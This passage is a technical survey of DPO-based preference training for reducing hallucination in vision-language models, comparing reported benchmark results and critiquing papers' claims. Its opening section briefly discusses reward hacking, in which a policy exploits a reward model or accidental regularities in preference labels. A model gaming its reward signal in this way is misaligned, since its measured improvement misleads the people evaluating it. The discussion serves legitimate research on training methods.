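Supporters of offline training start with its lower requirements. A PPO run like LLaVA-RLHF's needs extra models in memory and hundreds of rounds of sampling, while DPO needs only a policy, a reference policy and a file of preference pairs.

### What DPO removes

In *Strengthening Multimodal Large Language Model with Bootstrapped Preference Optimization*, Pi, Han and colleagues (2024) make the usual complaints about PPO, that it is unstable, needs many samples, and typically loads four models at once. DPO loads two, and because the reference policy and the preference pairs never change, a developer can compute the reference probabilities in advance and train with only one model in memory.

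DPO also has a simpler gradient than PPO. Sampling a response is a series of discrete choices, so PPO cannot differentiate the reward with respect to the policy's parameters. It instead estimates an update direction from a batch of samples, and errors in the value model affect the estimate. The DPO loss depends only on the probabilities the policy assigns to existing responses, so backpropagation gives its exact gradient for each batch. However, a lower loss on the stored pairs does not guarantee fewer hallucinations in new responses, and most objections to DPO are based on this.

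DPO also has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. Pi and colleagues expect reward hacking to be worse with images because they make preferences harder to model. Later evidence supports the concern that reward models are bad at detecting hallucinations. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *MM-RLHF*, trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on more than 120,000 pairs ranked by people. It scored 50.5 on the hallucination part of a benchmark for reward models, compared with 67.6 for GPT-4o. Offline labels can also be wrong, but a policy trained on a fixed set of them cannot generate new outputs during training to exploit further errors.

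The claim about stability has less evidence behind it. Pi and colleagues cite a 2019 paper on machine translation and did not run PPO themselves. *RLHF-V* also describes DPO as more stable, but the only PPO-trained model in the paper is LLaVA-RLHF, which another group trained.

### Labels that point at the wrong words

A single preference between two long descriptions is a coarse label. If one description invents a banana and the other miscounts the chairs, annotators often cannot agree on which is better. *RLHF-V* separates the differences between a chosen and a rejected response into what people actually prefer, accidental regularities (the chosen responses may happen to use certain words more often), and different ways of phrasing the same thing. A policy that learns the accidental regularities exploits the labels much as a PPO policy exploits a reward model.

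The proposed remedy was to have annotators rewrite only the wrong segments. If the model wrote "A bowl of oranges sits on a wooden table, with a single banana beside it", the annotator might change the ending to "with more oranges around it". The two responses are identical up to the correction, so the log-ratios for that shared text cancel in the DPO margin. The loss therefore neither rewards nor penalizes the accurate words about the bowl, whereas PPO penalized them along with the banana.

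Muffin, the 13-billion-parameter model that the researchers wanted to improve, generated responses to about 1,400 prompts, and annotators corrected them. The corrected responses averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments. Objects accounted for 41 per cent of the corrections, positions for 20 per cent and numbers for 17 per cent.

A variant of the loss, dense DPO, gives corrected tokens more weight. Let $u$ be the unchanged tokens of a response and $c$ the corrected ones. Dense DPO replaces the log-probability of the response with

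$$\frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{t\in u}\log\pi(y_t\mid m,x,y_{<t})+\gamma\sum_{t\in c}\log\pi(y_t\mid m,x,y_{<t})\Big],\qquad N=|u|+\gamma|c|$$

and $\gamma$ is 5. In a response of 60 tokens with 10 corrected ones, the corrected tokens make up half of the total weight instead of a sixth. Dividing by $N$ keeps length from affecting the score.

For the main test, people marked the hallucinations in responses to 146 prompts. The table gives the percentage of responses with at least one hallucination of each type. Every version of RLHF-V also had supervised training on VQAv2, a set of short questions about images with human answers, so the table has a row for that training alone.

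| Model | Objects | Positions | Numbers | Any type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muffin | 33.6 | 16.4 | 26.0 | 74.7 |
| Muffin, VQAv2 training only | 34.3 | 17.1 | 17.1 | 65.1 |
| Muffin, VQAv2 and plain DPO | 21.9 | 11.6 | 11.6 | 57.5 |
| Muffin, VQAv2 and dense DPO (RLHF-V) | 21.9 | 7.5 | 14.4 | 55.5 |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 37.7 | 17.8 | 18.5 | 72.6 |

The 34.8 per cent reduction in hallucination reported in the abstract is the relative fall for objects only. For hallucinations of any type, the fall is 26 per cent, and half of it came from the VQAv2 training. The number of responses with a hallucination fell from 109 to 95 after VQAv2, then to 84 with plain DPO or 81 with the weighting. The fall in object hallucinations came entirely from the preference training, since VQAv2 did not reduce them. The weighting made little difference, reducing hallucinations about positions and increasing those about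 numbers by a few responses each.

The abstract also claims that the model outperforms LLaVA-RLHF, which had 10,000 labels. The margin is wide (55.5 against 72.6), but the two models have different image encoders, language models and supervised training, so it cannot be attributed to the algorithm. LLaVA-RLHF is also well ahead on LLaVA-Bench's complex reasoning questions, 111.4 to 91.6. In a fairer test, which kept the offline approach and changed only the labels, the model hallucinated about as often with 200 corrections as with roughly ten times as many of LLaVA-RLHF's whole-response preferences. This is good evidence that corrections are more useful per label than rankings. But Muffin had written the responses that people corrected and not those in LLaVA-RLHF's data, which may explain some of the advantage. When the researchers used the same corrections to train LLaVA, its hallucination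 rate fell by only 5.9 per cent in relative terms.

The researchers also took the ten most common objects in living rooms, kitchens, bathrooms and streets, and measured how much more often a model invented them when the image showed that scene. The average increase was 9.2 percentage points for LLaVA-1.5, 5.2 for LLaVA-RLHF and 1.7 for RLHF-V. They interpreted this as robustness to guessing objects from the scene, but RLHF-V's rates were low everywhere. In living rooms its rate rose from 5.5 to 8.0 per cent and LLaVA-RLHF's from 23.7 to 34.5 per cent, a relative increase of about 45 per cent for both. Training made these hallucinations rarer, but did not clearly make them less dependent on the scene.

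### Pairs without annotators

Paying people to correct text limits the size of the dataset, so several groups produce preference pairs automatically. In bootstrapped preference optimization (BPO), Pi and colleagues take the chosen responses, mostly written by GPT-4 models, from existing training sets and have the vision-language model or its language component generate the rejected ones.

Pi and colleagues create flawed answers to pair with good ones in two ways. The first is to add noise to the image's features and have the model answer. In their example, as the noise increases, the probability of the word "bear" falls while those of "person" and "man" rise and overtake it. The resulting answer shows what the model would generate from language habits alone. The second is to prompt the model's language component, without the image, to rewrite a good answer with plausible errors, such as an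 extra object or a changed colour. They built about 168,000 pairs with these methods.

With LLaVA-1.5-7B, BPO reduced the share of Object HalBench descriptions containing a hallucination from 45.9 to 31.9 per cent. It also raised the score on MM-Vet, a test of general ability with open questions, from 31.7 to 36.8. Supervised training on the chosen responses alone reached 33.3, so most of the gain came from the rejected ones. Using responses to the noisy image as the rejected ones also gave a higher score than using ordinary samples from the model (34.3 against 32.4). Pi and colleagues ran the last two comparisons on MM-Vet, which does not measure hallucination directly.

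*Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (Compagnoni, Caffagni and colleagues, 2025) automates the ranking instead. Its method, CHAIR-DPO, samples both responses from the starting model, as RLAIF-V does. An object detector then lists the objects in the image, and the response with the lower CHAIR score becomes the chosen one. Discarding ties left 70,000 pairs for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The share of responses with a hallucination fell from 35.0 to 14.7 per cent on AMBER and from 47.4 to 8.6 per cent on Object HalBench.

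Those reductions are among the largest reported for any offline method on this base model, but the tests closely resemble the training signal. The detector detects objects in COCO's categories, and Object HalBench counts objects in the same categories. The AMBER result is more convincing because AMBER uses its own list, though it also counts only objects.

### Learning from text alone

A policy can fit preference pairs without using the image if the chosen text differs from the rejected text in some regular way. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *mDPO* by training Bunny, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 10,000 pairs from VLFeedback, once with the images and once without. The two models scored about the same on MMHal-Bench, and the one trained without images may have been slightly ahead.

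The experiment is striking but small. Normal DPO raised Bunny's average only from 2.11 to 2.28 out of 6, so there was little improvement that the images could have caused. The benchmark's usual judge does not see the image either.

Their remedy adds a second kind of pair, in which the text is the same and the image differs. The rejected image $m_l$ is a random crop of less than 20 per cent of the original $m_w$:

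$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{image}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid m_w,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid m_w,x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid m_l,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid m_l,x)}\right)$$

Suppose the crop shows only a corner of the table. The reference policy gives the sentence about the bowl of oranges a higher probability with the full photograph than with the crop. A policy that ignored images would give the sentence the same probability with both images, so its margin would be negative and its loss higher than at the start of training. The policy can lower the loss below its starting value only by depending on the image more than the reference policy does.

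Wang and colleagues also add an anchor, $-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)$, computed on the chosen response. Plain DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses, so it is the same for +2 and −3 as for −1 and −6. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, the anchor is 0.60 in the first case and 0.74 in the second, so the penalty is larger when the policy has made the chosen response less likely.

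On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the share of AMBER responses with a hallucination was 34.7 per cent before training, 34.5 after plain DPO and 24.5 after mDPO. On MMHal-Bench, plain DPO raised the hallucination rate from 57 to 65 per cent, while mDPO lowered it to 54. Experts comparing Bunny's answers after each kind of training preferred plain DPO's in only 11 per cent of cases. Plain DPO and mDPO used the same 10,000 preference pairs and settings, so the difference came from the loss function.

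### Coverage and general ability

A model can hallucinate less by mentioning less, and some ways of building preference pairs encourage this. Suppose the image shows a table, a bowl, some oranges and a chair. One response names only the table and the bowl, while another names all four and adds a banana. CHAIR-DPO prefers the first because it names nothing that isn't there, although the second correctly names twice as many objects.

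The table collects AMBER results from Wang and colleagues, Compagnoni and colleagues, and *DA-DPO* (Qiu, Ning and colleagues, 2026). *DA-DPO* weights each preference pair according to how easy it is to tell the two responses apart.

| Starting model | Training | Hal before | Hal after | Coverage before | Coverage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | DPO, VLFeedback pairs | 34.7 | 34.5 | 51.8 | 55.1 |
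| LLaVA-1.5-7B | mDPO, VLFeedback pairs | 34.7 | 24.5 | 51.8 | 52.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | CHAIR-DPO, β = 0.5 | 35.0 | 18.4 | 51.7 | 48.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | CHAIR-DPO, β = 0.2 | 35.0 | 14.7 | 51.7 | 46.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | DPO, BPO pairs | 36.4 | 35.7 | 51.0 | 58.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | DA-DPO, BPO pairs | 36.4 | 28.0 | 51.0 | 57.4 |
| Bunny-3B | mDPO, VLFeedback pairs | 64.9 | 37.7 | 75.6 | 67.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | DPO, BPO pairs | 70.4 | 59.0 | 74.8 | 66.5 |
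| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | DA-DPO, BPO pairs | 70.4 | 51.8 | 74.8 | 64.1 |

Plain DPO raised coverage on LLaVA-1.5-7B, and with BPO pairs it cut the share of mentioned objects that were wrong from 7.8 to 5.5 per cent, although the Hal scores alone show no benefit. Coverage fell mainly in models that started near 75 per cent, probably because they had more to lose. Bunny lost more than a tenth of its coverage, a drop that Wang and colleagues call minor. In CHAIR-DPO, $\beta$ sets the strength of the KL penalty, and a weaker penalty reduces both hallucinations and coverage.

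Damage to general ability is harder to see because it depends on the test. Long and colleagues' DPO run improved captions but lowered accuracy on AMBER's yes/no questions. Qiu and colleagues report four general tests, three of which are in the table: LLaVA-Bench; GQA, which asks questions about objects and their relations; and SEED-Bench, which is multiple choice. The fourth, MME, uses yes/no questions, and LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on its perception part fell from 1,511 to about 1,410 after training with either DPO or DA-DPO.

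| Starting model | Training | LLaVA-Bench | GQA | SEED-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | none | 63.8 | 62.0 | 66.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | DPO | 70.5 | 45.3 | 57.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | DA-DPO | 75.4 | 59.8 | 64.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | none | 71.2 | 63.0 | 67.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | DPO | 74.1 | 60.9 | 53.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | DA-DPO | 74.5 | 61.5 | 61.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | none | 80.0 | 59.6 | 75.8 |
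| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | DPO | 72.9 | 55.0 | 73.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | DA-DPO | 73.7 | 59.2 | 75.6 |

On the smallest LLaVA-1.5, DPO improved conversation but badly lowered the GQA score. The DPO scores for this model come from weights that Pi and colleagues released, from the same model family they had reported as better on MM-Vet. The gap between 70.5 and 75.4 on LLaVA-Bench could therefore come from differences between two groups' training runs as well as between two losses. For the other two starting models, the gap is less than one point. DA-DPO's advantage on GQA and SEED-Bench is more consistent across the three models.

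Qiu and colleagues blame easy pairs, in which the chosen and rejected responses are obviously different. The policy keeps widening the margin on these pairs and learns little from the hard ones. They estimate each pair's difficulty using CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, and the probabilities that LLaVA itself assigns to the two responses. They then multiply each pair's margin by a factor between 1 and 2, which is larger for easier pairs.

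This reduces the weight of easy pairs, but only late in training. With a base $\beta$ of 0.2, an easy pair with a factor of 2 starts with twice the gradient of a pair with a factor of 1. The two gradients are equal when the log-ratio gap reaches about 4.4 nats, and at 10 nats the easy pair's gradient is less than a third of the other's. In MM-RLHF, Zhang and colleagues also use a larger $\beta$ for pairs with a larger gap in reward, but they describe it as giving clear-cut pairs more influence, which is true early in training.

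Easy pairs are probably not the whole explanation. When Qiu and colleagues removed the easiest 10, 25 or 50 per cent of the pairs, GQA scores stayed between 53 and 56 and SEED-Bench scores between 50 and 52, still far below the untrained model. They think filtering also discarded useful variety. The choice of dataset mattered more. Plain DPO scored 59.8 on GQA when trained on 10,000 pairs from VLFeedback, and 60.7 when trained on LLaVA-RLHF's human-labelled pairs. BPO's dataset is much larger and its responses come from a different source, and these runs don't separate the effects of size and source.

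MM-RLHF avoided most of the damage by using broader data. Its preference pairs cover charts, mathematics, video and safety as well as ordinary photographs, and Zhang and colleagues added a supervised loss to DPO for stability. After training, LLaVA-OneVision-7B improved from 62.3 to 69.3 on a test of reading text in images and stayed level on MMBench, with small losses on high-resolution images. Hallucination also changed little. The hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench stayed at 38.54 per cent, although the average score rose from 3.22 to 4.08, and the share of descriptions with a hallucination on Object HalBench fell only from 44.0 to 41.7 per cent.

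### Errors that are not in the dataset

A fixed set of pairs can only correct the errors it contains. Pi and colleagues found that during BPO training, the probabilities of the rejected responses fell steadily while those of the chosen ones stayed roughly level. The lost probability must have gone to responses outside the pairs, which nobody had judged. If the policy stops writing "banana" and starts writing "lemon", which is also wrong, the pairs may contain nothing to correct the new error. In PPO, the policy would sample the response with "lemon", and the reward model might penalize it.

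Compagnoni and colleagues point out that a developer can repeat their procedure, sampling new pairs from the trained model and using that model as the next reference policy. A detector does the ranking, so additional rounds need no new human labels. Repeating the procedure would answer much of the objection, but it would require the sampling that offline training was supposed to avoid. Their reported results come from a single round.

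Zhang and colleagues had a large set of human-ranked pairs and a reward model trained on it, which is most of what a direct comparison with PPO would need. Their main experiments did not include PPO, and used the reward model only to rank and weight pairs for DPO. The closest they came to such a comparison was testing whether LLaVA-OneVision-7B could improve on its own responses. They sampled eight responses per prompt by default, ranked them with various reward models and trained with DPO on the resulting pairs. Better reward models helped slightly, but every version did far worse than DPO on the human-ranked pairs, whose responses came from stronger models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

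Zhang and colleagues give two reasons against training a model on its own responses, and both would apply to PPO. First, a small model may give the same wrong answer to a hard multiple-choice question in all eight samples, leaving no good response to reward. Second, outside everyday photographs and conversation, existing reward models lack the knowledge to pick the best sample. Using responses from a stronger model avoids the first problem. However, Zhang and colleagues also found that for long or conversational prompts, a handful of samples usually included a reasonably good one. Most work on hallucination involves describing images, which is a prompt of this kind, so their case against self-generated responses is weakest there.

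## The case that self-generated data matters more than the algorithm

In the MM-RLHF experiments, LLaVA-OneVision-7B learned far more from stronger models' responses than from its own. For hallucination, Yang and colleagues argue that models learn more from their own responses, because DPO cannot learn from a chosen response that the reference policy would almost never generate. This would explain why results vary so much between DPO methods. If they are right, DPO on self-generated responses should gain much of the advantage claimed for online reinforcement learning, and the choice between PPO and DPO matters less.

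### Why an unlikely response might be impossible to learn

The argument starts from the KL term in the objective that PPO and DPO share. Leaving out the image and prompt, a single response $y$ contributes

$$\pi_\theta(y)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

to the divergence. Suppose the trained policy gives a human-written description a probability of 0.01. If the reference policy gives it one in a million, the contribution is about 0.09 nats. If the reference policy gives it $e^{-1000}$, the contribution is about 10 nats, and it grows without limit as the reference probability approaches zero. No finite reward could then pay for the penalty, so Yang and colleagues conclude that such a response can never be learned.

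PPO has the same penalty, but the argument is that only DPO has this problem, because PPO samples its responses from the policy. But PPO avoids the problem by never sampling the unlikely description, so it cannot learn from it either.

Yang and colleagues use the argument to explain earlier results with LLaVA-1.5-7B, which starts with an AMBER hallucination rate (Hal) of 34.7 per cent. POVID and HALVA, which insert errors into reference answers, reached 34.3 and 32.2. HA-DPO, which has GPT-4 correct the model's responses, reached 35.6. RLAIF-V, in which the model writes both responses, reached 16.2. These results fit the argument, but the methods also differ in their labels and in the number of pairs, which ranges from 6,000 to 21,500. HSA-DPO is a clear exception on the 13-billion-parameter model. It trains on corrected responses, which Yang and colleagues class as off-policy, but reached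 13.4, close to the 12.8 of their own method.

### Large penalties are still finite

A language model computes token probabilities with a softmax function, which never gives exactly zero, so the penalty is always finite. Suppose the reference policy gives a particular description of the oranges a probability of $e^{-100}$, and training raises it to 0.5 while scaling down everything else evenly. The divergence is

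$$0.5\log\frac{0.5}{e^{-100}}+0.5\log\frac{0.5}{1-e^{-100}}\approx 49\ \text{nats}$$

With a $\beta$ of 0.1, the penalty for this change is 4.9 units of reward. The best policy would make the change only if the description's reward were about 10 units above that of the usual responses. Under the Bradley–Terry model, judges would then prefer the description about 22,000 times for every time they preferred a usual response. Real preferences are rarely that lopsided, so the conclusion nearly holds for a whole response.

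But almost any long response is this improbable, including the model's own. In *OViP*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) sampled responses from LLaVA-1.5-7B and measured an average log-probability of −0.90 per token under the model. A 100-token response at that average has a probability of about $e^{-90}$. A single probability threshold, as in Yang and colleagues' definition of on-policy, therefore can't suit both a one-word answer and a long description. Probability per token is a more useful measure, and Yang and colleagues use per-token measures in their own experiments.

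By this measure, most corrections incur only a small penalty. Suppose the policy is about to write "banana", and the reference policy gives the correct word a probability of 0.001. Raising that probability to 0.5 adds about 2.8 nats of KL divergence, a penalty of 0.28 units of reward. The correct word needs a reward advantage of only about 0.7, which corresponds to judges preferring the corrected version two times in three.

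### How the gradient shrinks

Yang and colleagues have a second argument, about the size of DPO's updates. Let $\Delta$ be the margin, which is $\beta$ times the gap between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses. The loss for one pair is $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$, and its derivative with respect to $\Delta$ is $-(1-\sigma(\Delta))$, which equals $-\sigma(-\Delta)$. The reference policy is frozen, so only the trained policy's probabilities have a gradient, and the chain rule gives

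$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\beta\,\sigma(-\Delta)\Big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l)\Big]$$

The weight $\sigma(-\Delta)$ is 0.5 when the margin is zero and falls as the margin grows. With a $\beta$ of 0.1:

| Gap between the log-ratios (nats) | Margin | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.12 |
| 40 | 4 | 0.018 |
| 60 | 6 | 0.002 |

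The margin depends on how much the probabilities have changed, not on how high they are. If training raises a chosen response from $e^{-100}$ to $e^{-60}$ and leaves the rejected one unchanged, the weight falls to 0.018 although the policy will still almost never generate the chosen response. Yang and colleagues' own measurements suggest that a single update is not enough to cause this, although they argue that it is. After DPO alone, the average log-probability of the corrected responses had barely changed. The log-ratio of a chosen response is that change summed over its tokens, so it cannot have been large enough to drive the weight to zero.

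Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim in *P²-DPO* that the gradient vanishes because dividing by a reference probability near zero makes the log-ratio infinite. This overlooks the numerator, which is the policy's own probability. At the start of training the policy and the reference policy are the same model, so the log-ratio is 0 for every response, however unlikely, and the gradient weight is 0.5. The weight stays high for small corrections. For example, when the policy has raised the probability of the correct word from 0.001 to 0.5, the log-ratio is 6.2, and the weight is still 0.35 if the probability of the rejected response has not changed.

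A third argument, from Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) in *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation*, concerns a model whose most likely next word is a hallucination. Suppose the model gives "banana" a probability of 0.5, "orange" 0.3 and "clementine" 0.001, and the stored answer says "clementine". Training on that answer raises the probability of "clementine" and lowers the other two, but "banana" stays ahead of "orange". They conclude that training on answers the model did not generate leaves the most likely hallucination in place, whereas training on a self-generated answer containing "orange" would raise the probability of a word the model was already close to choosing.

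The intuition is reasonable, but the proof is weaker than claimed. The claim that the gap between "banana" and "orange" never shrinks rests on a sign error. Under the paper's own equations, the gap narrows and only the order of the two words is preserved. The proof also doesn't rule out "clementine" overtaking both. And it covers only training towards a target word, while DPO also lowers the probability of the rejected response, so a pair that rejects "banana" would lower its probability directly.

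### Training on the corrections first

Yang and colleagues' remedy, On-Policy Alignment (OPA), makes the corrections likely before DPO begins. They sampled responses from LLaVA-1.5 for 4,800 prompts and had GPT-4V score each sentence and rewrite the wrong ones with as few changes as possible. They then ran two epochs of SFT on the corrected responses and on reference answers from the RLAIF-V dataset. The resulting model was both the starting point and the reference policy for DPO. Because SFT has no KL penalty, the policy could move towards the corrections without being penalized, and DPO then measured divergence from the SFT model.

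| Training | 7B: Hal | 7B: coverage | 13B: Hal | 13B: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7 | 51.6 | 31.8 | 51.9 |
| SFT on the corrections | 23.2 | 52.8 | 21.4 | 54.1 |
| DPO alone | 22.6 | 48.0 | 27.5 | 50.4 |
| SFT, then DPO | 11.6 | 47.9 | 12.8 | 48.3 |

On the smaller model, DPO alone lowered Hal by 12.1 percentage points, slightly more than SFT did, so "never learned" is too strong. Together the two stages lowered it by 23.1 points, close to the 23.6-point sum of their separate gains, so these figures show no sign that SFT made DPO work better. The larger model's results give the theory more support. There, DPO lowered Hal by 4.3 points on its own and by 8.6 after SFT. When the data doubled from 2,400 to 4,800 examples, Hal on that model rose from 25.6 to 27.5 with DPO alone but fell from 15.7 to 12.8 with both stages.

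To show the constraint at work, Yang and colleagues measured the average KL divergence per token along 200 heavily corrected responses. For the smaller model:

| Policy | Compared with | KL per token (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO alone | untrained model | 0.039 |
| SFT | untrained model | 0.276 |
| SFT, then DPO | SFT model | 0.025 |
| SFT, then DPO | untrained model | 0.371 |

Yang and colleagues take the gap between 0.039 and 0.371 as evidence that DPO alone cannot reach the corrections. But DPO moved the policy no further after SFT, when the corrections were already likely, than it did before SFT. This may be because of the learning rate, which started 20 times lower for DPO ($10^{-6}$) than for SFT ($2\times10^{-5}$). They do not report a run of DPO alone with a higher rate. The experiment shows that SFT on minimal corrections followed by DPO works well, but it doesn't establish that unlikely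 responses held DPO back.

SFT raised coverage slightly, so the fall came from the DPO stage. In one example, the untrained 13-billion-parameter model describes three people walking through a field surrounded by trees and gives details about each person's backpack. The fully trained model mentions neither the trees nor the backpacks. Microsoft Research's blog post *OPA-DPO* calls this a conservative strategy that favours what the model can verify. The same caution helps with questions about things that aren't in the picture. Asked to describe a girl's outfit when the picture shows a basketball, the untrained model accepts the false premise, while the trained one can point it out.

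The DPO stage also depends on two extra loss terms adapted from mDPO, the image pairs and the anchor. Without the image term, 15.7 per cent of the smaller model's AMBER descriptions got stuck repeating a sentence or phrase, compared with 6.7 per cent without the anchor and 0.6 per cent with both terms. Raising the image term to five times its chosen weight lowered Hal to 9.3, the lowest value reported, but 20.8 per cent of descriptions then had this problem and the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench rose from 45 to 59 per cent.

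### Changing who wrote the chosen response

RLAIF-V was the strongest evidence for self-generated pairs before OPA-DPO. It uses a stronger open model, LLaVA-NeXT, to rank the policy's own responses. In Yang and colleagues' tests of the 7-billion-parameter models, RLAIF-V hallucinated more than OPA-DPO on AMBER (a Hal of 16.2 against 11.6) but had higher coverage (50.4 against 47.9) and hallucinated in fewer MMHal-Bench answers (38 per cent against 45). It used 16,000 pairs to OPA-DPO's 4,800. Yang and colleagues attribute its need for more data to errors that appear in both responses. If both mention a banana that isn't in the image, ranking one above the other cannot teach the policy to leave it out.

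Yu and colleagues use a classifier that judges whether a response contains any hallucination. For each prompt, the policy generates five responses. The one least likely to contain a hallucination becomes the chosen response, and the one most likely to becomes the rejected response. They discard the prompt if all five contain hallucinations or none do. The classifier is a version of Qwen2-VL-7B trained on 8,400 responses labelled by DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model. The classifier also receives a reference answer, so the method still needs a dataset of good answers.

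The first of their two training rounds uses dataset answers as chosen responses and the model's own hallucinations as rejected ones. The second uses new responses from the updated model for both. For comparison, they repeated the second round, replacing only the chosen responses with dataset answers. The second-round figures below come from plain DPO, without their full method's extra weighting of uncertain pairs.

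| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Object HalBench: descriptions with a hallucination (%) | MMHal-Bench: answers with a hallucination (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 55.0 | 61 |
| After round 1 | 48.7 | 50 |
| After round 2, dataset answers chosen | 24.3 | 48 |
| After round 2, own responses chosen | 13.7 | 34 |
| After round 2, own responses, no prompts discarded | 19.0 | 65 |

This is the most direct test of the origin of the data, because the algorithm, the prompts and the rejected responses stay the same. Self-generated chosen responses were clearly better on both benchmarks. The difference could be inflated because the first round, with dataset answers, made the model's responses much longer, which gives more room for errors. The classifier's labels also came from the same 0-to-6 scale that MMHal-Bench uses, which probably helps on that benchmark but not on Object HalBench. Yu and colleagues do not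 report coverage for this comparison, although their full method lowered it from 51.6 to 48.6 on AMBER.

The last row shows that, without the filter, the policy trained on nearly twice as many self-generated pairs and hallucinated in more MMHal-Bench answers than the untrained model. Self-generated data is useful only if its labels are good. Label quality may also explain the contrary result in MM-RLHF, where reward models ranked the self-generated responses and people ranked the foreign ones.

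*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes APASI, which avoids the need for a judge by having the model add errors to its own description. The original description becomes the chosen response and the altered version the rejected one. The method counts which objects the model tends to mention together, picks one that fits the scene but is missing from the description, and has the model write a sentence about it without seeing the image. That sentence replaces one in the original, more often a late one because hallucinations cluster towards the end. The chosen description may contain errors too, but the rejected one should contain more.

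One round of this lowered the share of Object HalBench descriptions with a hallucination from 51.0 to 38.1 per cent. Using dataset descriptions as the chosen responses gave the same result. This does not contradict Yu and colleagues, because the descriptions came from LLaVA's own SFT data and the model had already learned to write in that style. The realism of the inserted errors mattered more than the source of the chosen responses. The share was 44.4 per cent when the errors used random objects instead of likely companions. It was 66.7 per cent, worse than before training, when the model wrote the replacement sentence with no object suggested.

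In *P²-DPO*, the model writes the two responses in each pair from different versions of the image. In one kind of pair, the chosen response comes from the photograph plus an enlarged crop of the region the model attended to, and the rejected response comes from the photograph with that region erased. In the other kind, the rejected response comes from a noisy image, and the chosen one comes from a decoding method that favours words whose scores fall when noise is added. Zhang and colleagues call these pairs on-policy by definition. That claim is too strong for the first kind, because a description written with the help of a close-up may be unlikely when the policy sees only the original. However, they discard pairs whose two log-probabilities under the reference policy fall outside a set margin, which should remove some of the extreme cases.

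### Refreshing the responses during training

The methods differ in how often they replace responses that have gone out of date:

| Method | What decides which response is better | New responses |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | ranking by LLaVA-NeXT | over several rounds |
| Yu and colleagues' iterative DPO | hallucination classifier | once, before round 2 |
| OViP | scores from a text-only language model | at every training step |
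| APASI | errors inserted by the model | before each of three rounds |
| *P²-DPO* | which version of the image the model saw | none, as the frozen reference policy writes them |

For most of these, the published figures don't separate the effect of new responses from other changes. Yang and colleagues say only that RLAIF-V needs multiple iterative updates. Yu and colleagues' second round brought a large improvement, but it also ran for five epochs instead of one, with a $\beta$ of 0.1 instead of 0.5 and without the first round's supervised term. In their comparison, the second round halved the Object HalBench figure even when the chosen responses were dataset answers.

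Three rounds of APASI lowered the Object HalBench figure from 38.1 to 31.7 per cent, and the share of invented objects on AMBER from 6.0 to 5.7 per cent. The three-round version also cut the proportion of sentences replaced from 60 to 20 per cent over training, while the single round used 20 per cent throughout. Lu and colleagues separated the effects of the extra rounds and the falling replacement rate only on MM-Vet. With a fixed rate, new responses gave uneven gains from round to round. With the falling rate, the score rose steadily and ended 3.6 per cent above its first-round value. Adding images reduced hallucination more than adding rounds did, as a single round on 130,000 images instead of 23,000 lowered the Object HalBench figure to 23.2 per cent.

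OViP is a form of online DPO, which Amirloo and colleagues also tested. At each step the policy writes 16 responses to a prompt, and Qwen2.5-7B scores each from 0 to 10 against a reference answer, without seeing the image. A chosen response must score at least 6 and a rejected one at most 4, with a clear gap between the two scores. If the policy produces no usable pair but its worst response is poor, the reference answer becomes the chosen response, so some of the data is not self-generated.

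The language model then describes an image that would match the rejected response, and an image generator draws it. For the photograph of the oranges, the generated picture might include a banana. A second loss term, similar to mDPO's, uses the generated picture as the rejected image.

Liu and colleagues ran the cleanest test of whether it matters when responses are sampled. They trained on the model's own responses, once with responses sampled and filtered beforehand and once with responses sampled during training. They report the results as a Hallucination Reduction Index, which adds up improvements on five benchmarks and gives their own model 10 points after two epochs. Online training beat offline training by at least 4 points, both with plain DPO and with the full OViP loss. Plain online DPO also kept AMBER coverage above 50. The index depends on how much their own model improved on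 each benchmark, so small differences count for a lot on a benchmark where it gained little. But they report that online training was also better on every individual measure.

They attribute the gap to how the policy changes. At first the model concentrates its probability on a few responses, and both online and offline DPO make it slightly worse. As training continues, the online model spreads its probability more widely and receives more varied pairs, while the fixed responses in offline DPO match the policy less and less. The per-token log-probability of the model's own samples is consistent with this explanation, falling from −0.90 to −0.97 with offline DPO and to −1.08 with online DPO.

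Refreshing the data once was not enough in their experiments. DPO on an existing dataset scored 1.7 on the index, and an iterative version that used the model's own samples for the second epoch scored 1.3. Yu and colleagues got much better results with a similar schedule, so label quality or training settings probably matter as much as the refresh.

### When omissions count

Most of the evidence for self-generated data comes from measures that count false statements. Liu and colleagues retested released models with scores that also count what a description leaves out. The table's caption score combines coverage and accuracy the same way Long and colleagues' score does. The last column is the sum of the changes in accuracy on four general tests, in percentage points.

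| LLaVA-1.5-7B with | Invented objects, AMBER (%) | Coverage | Caption score | Index | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
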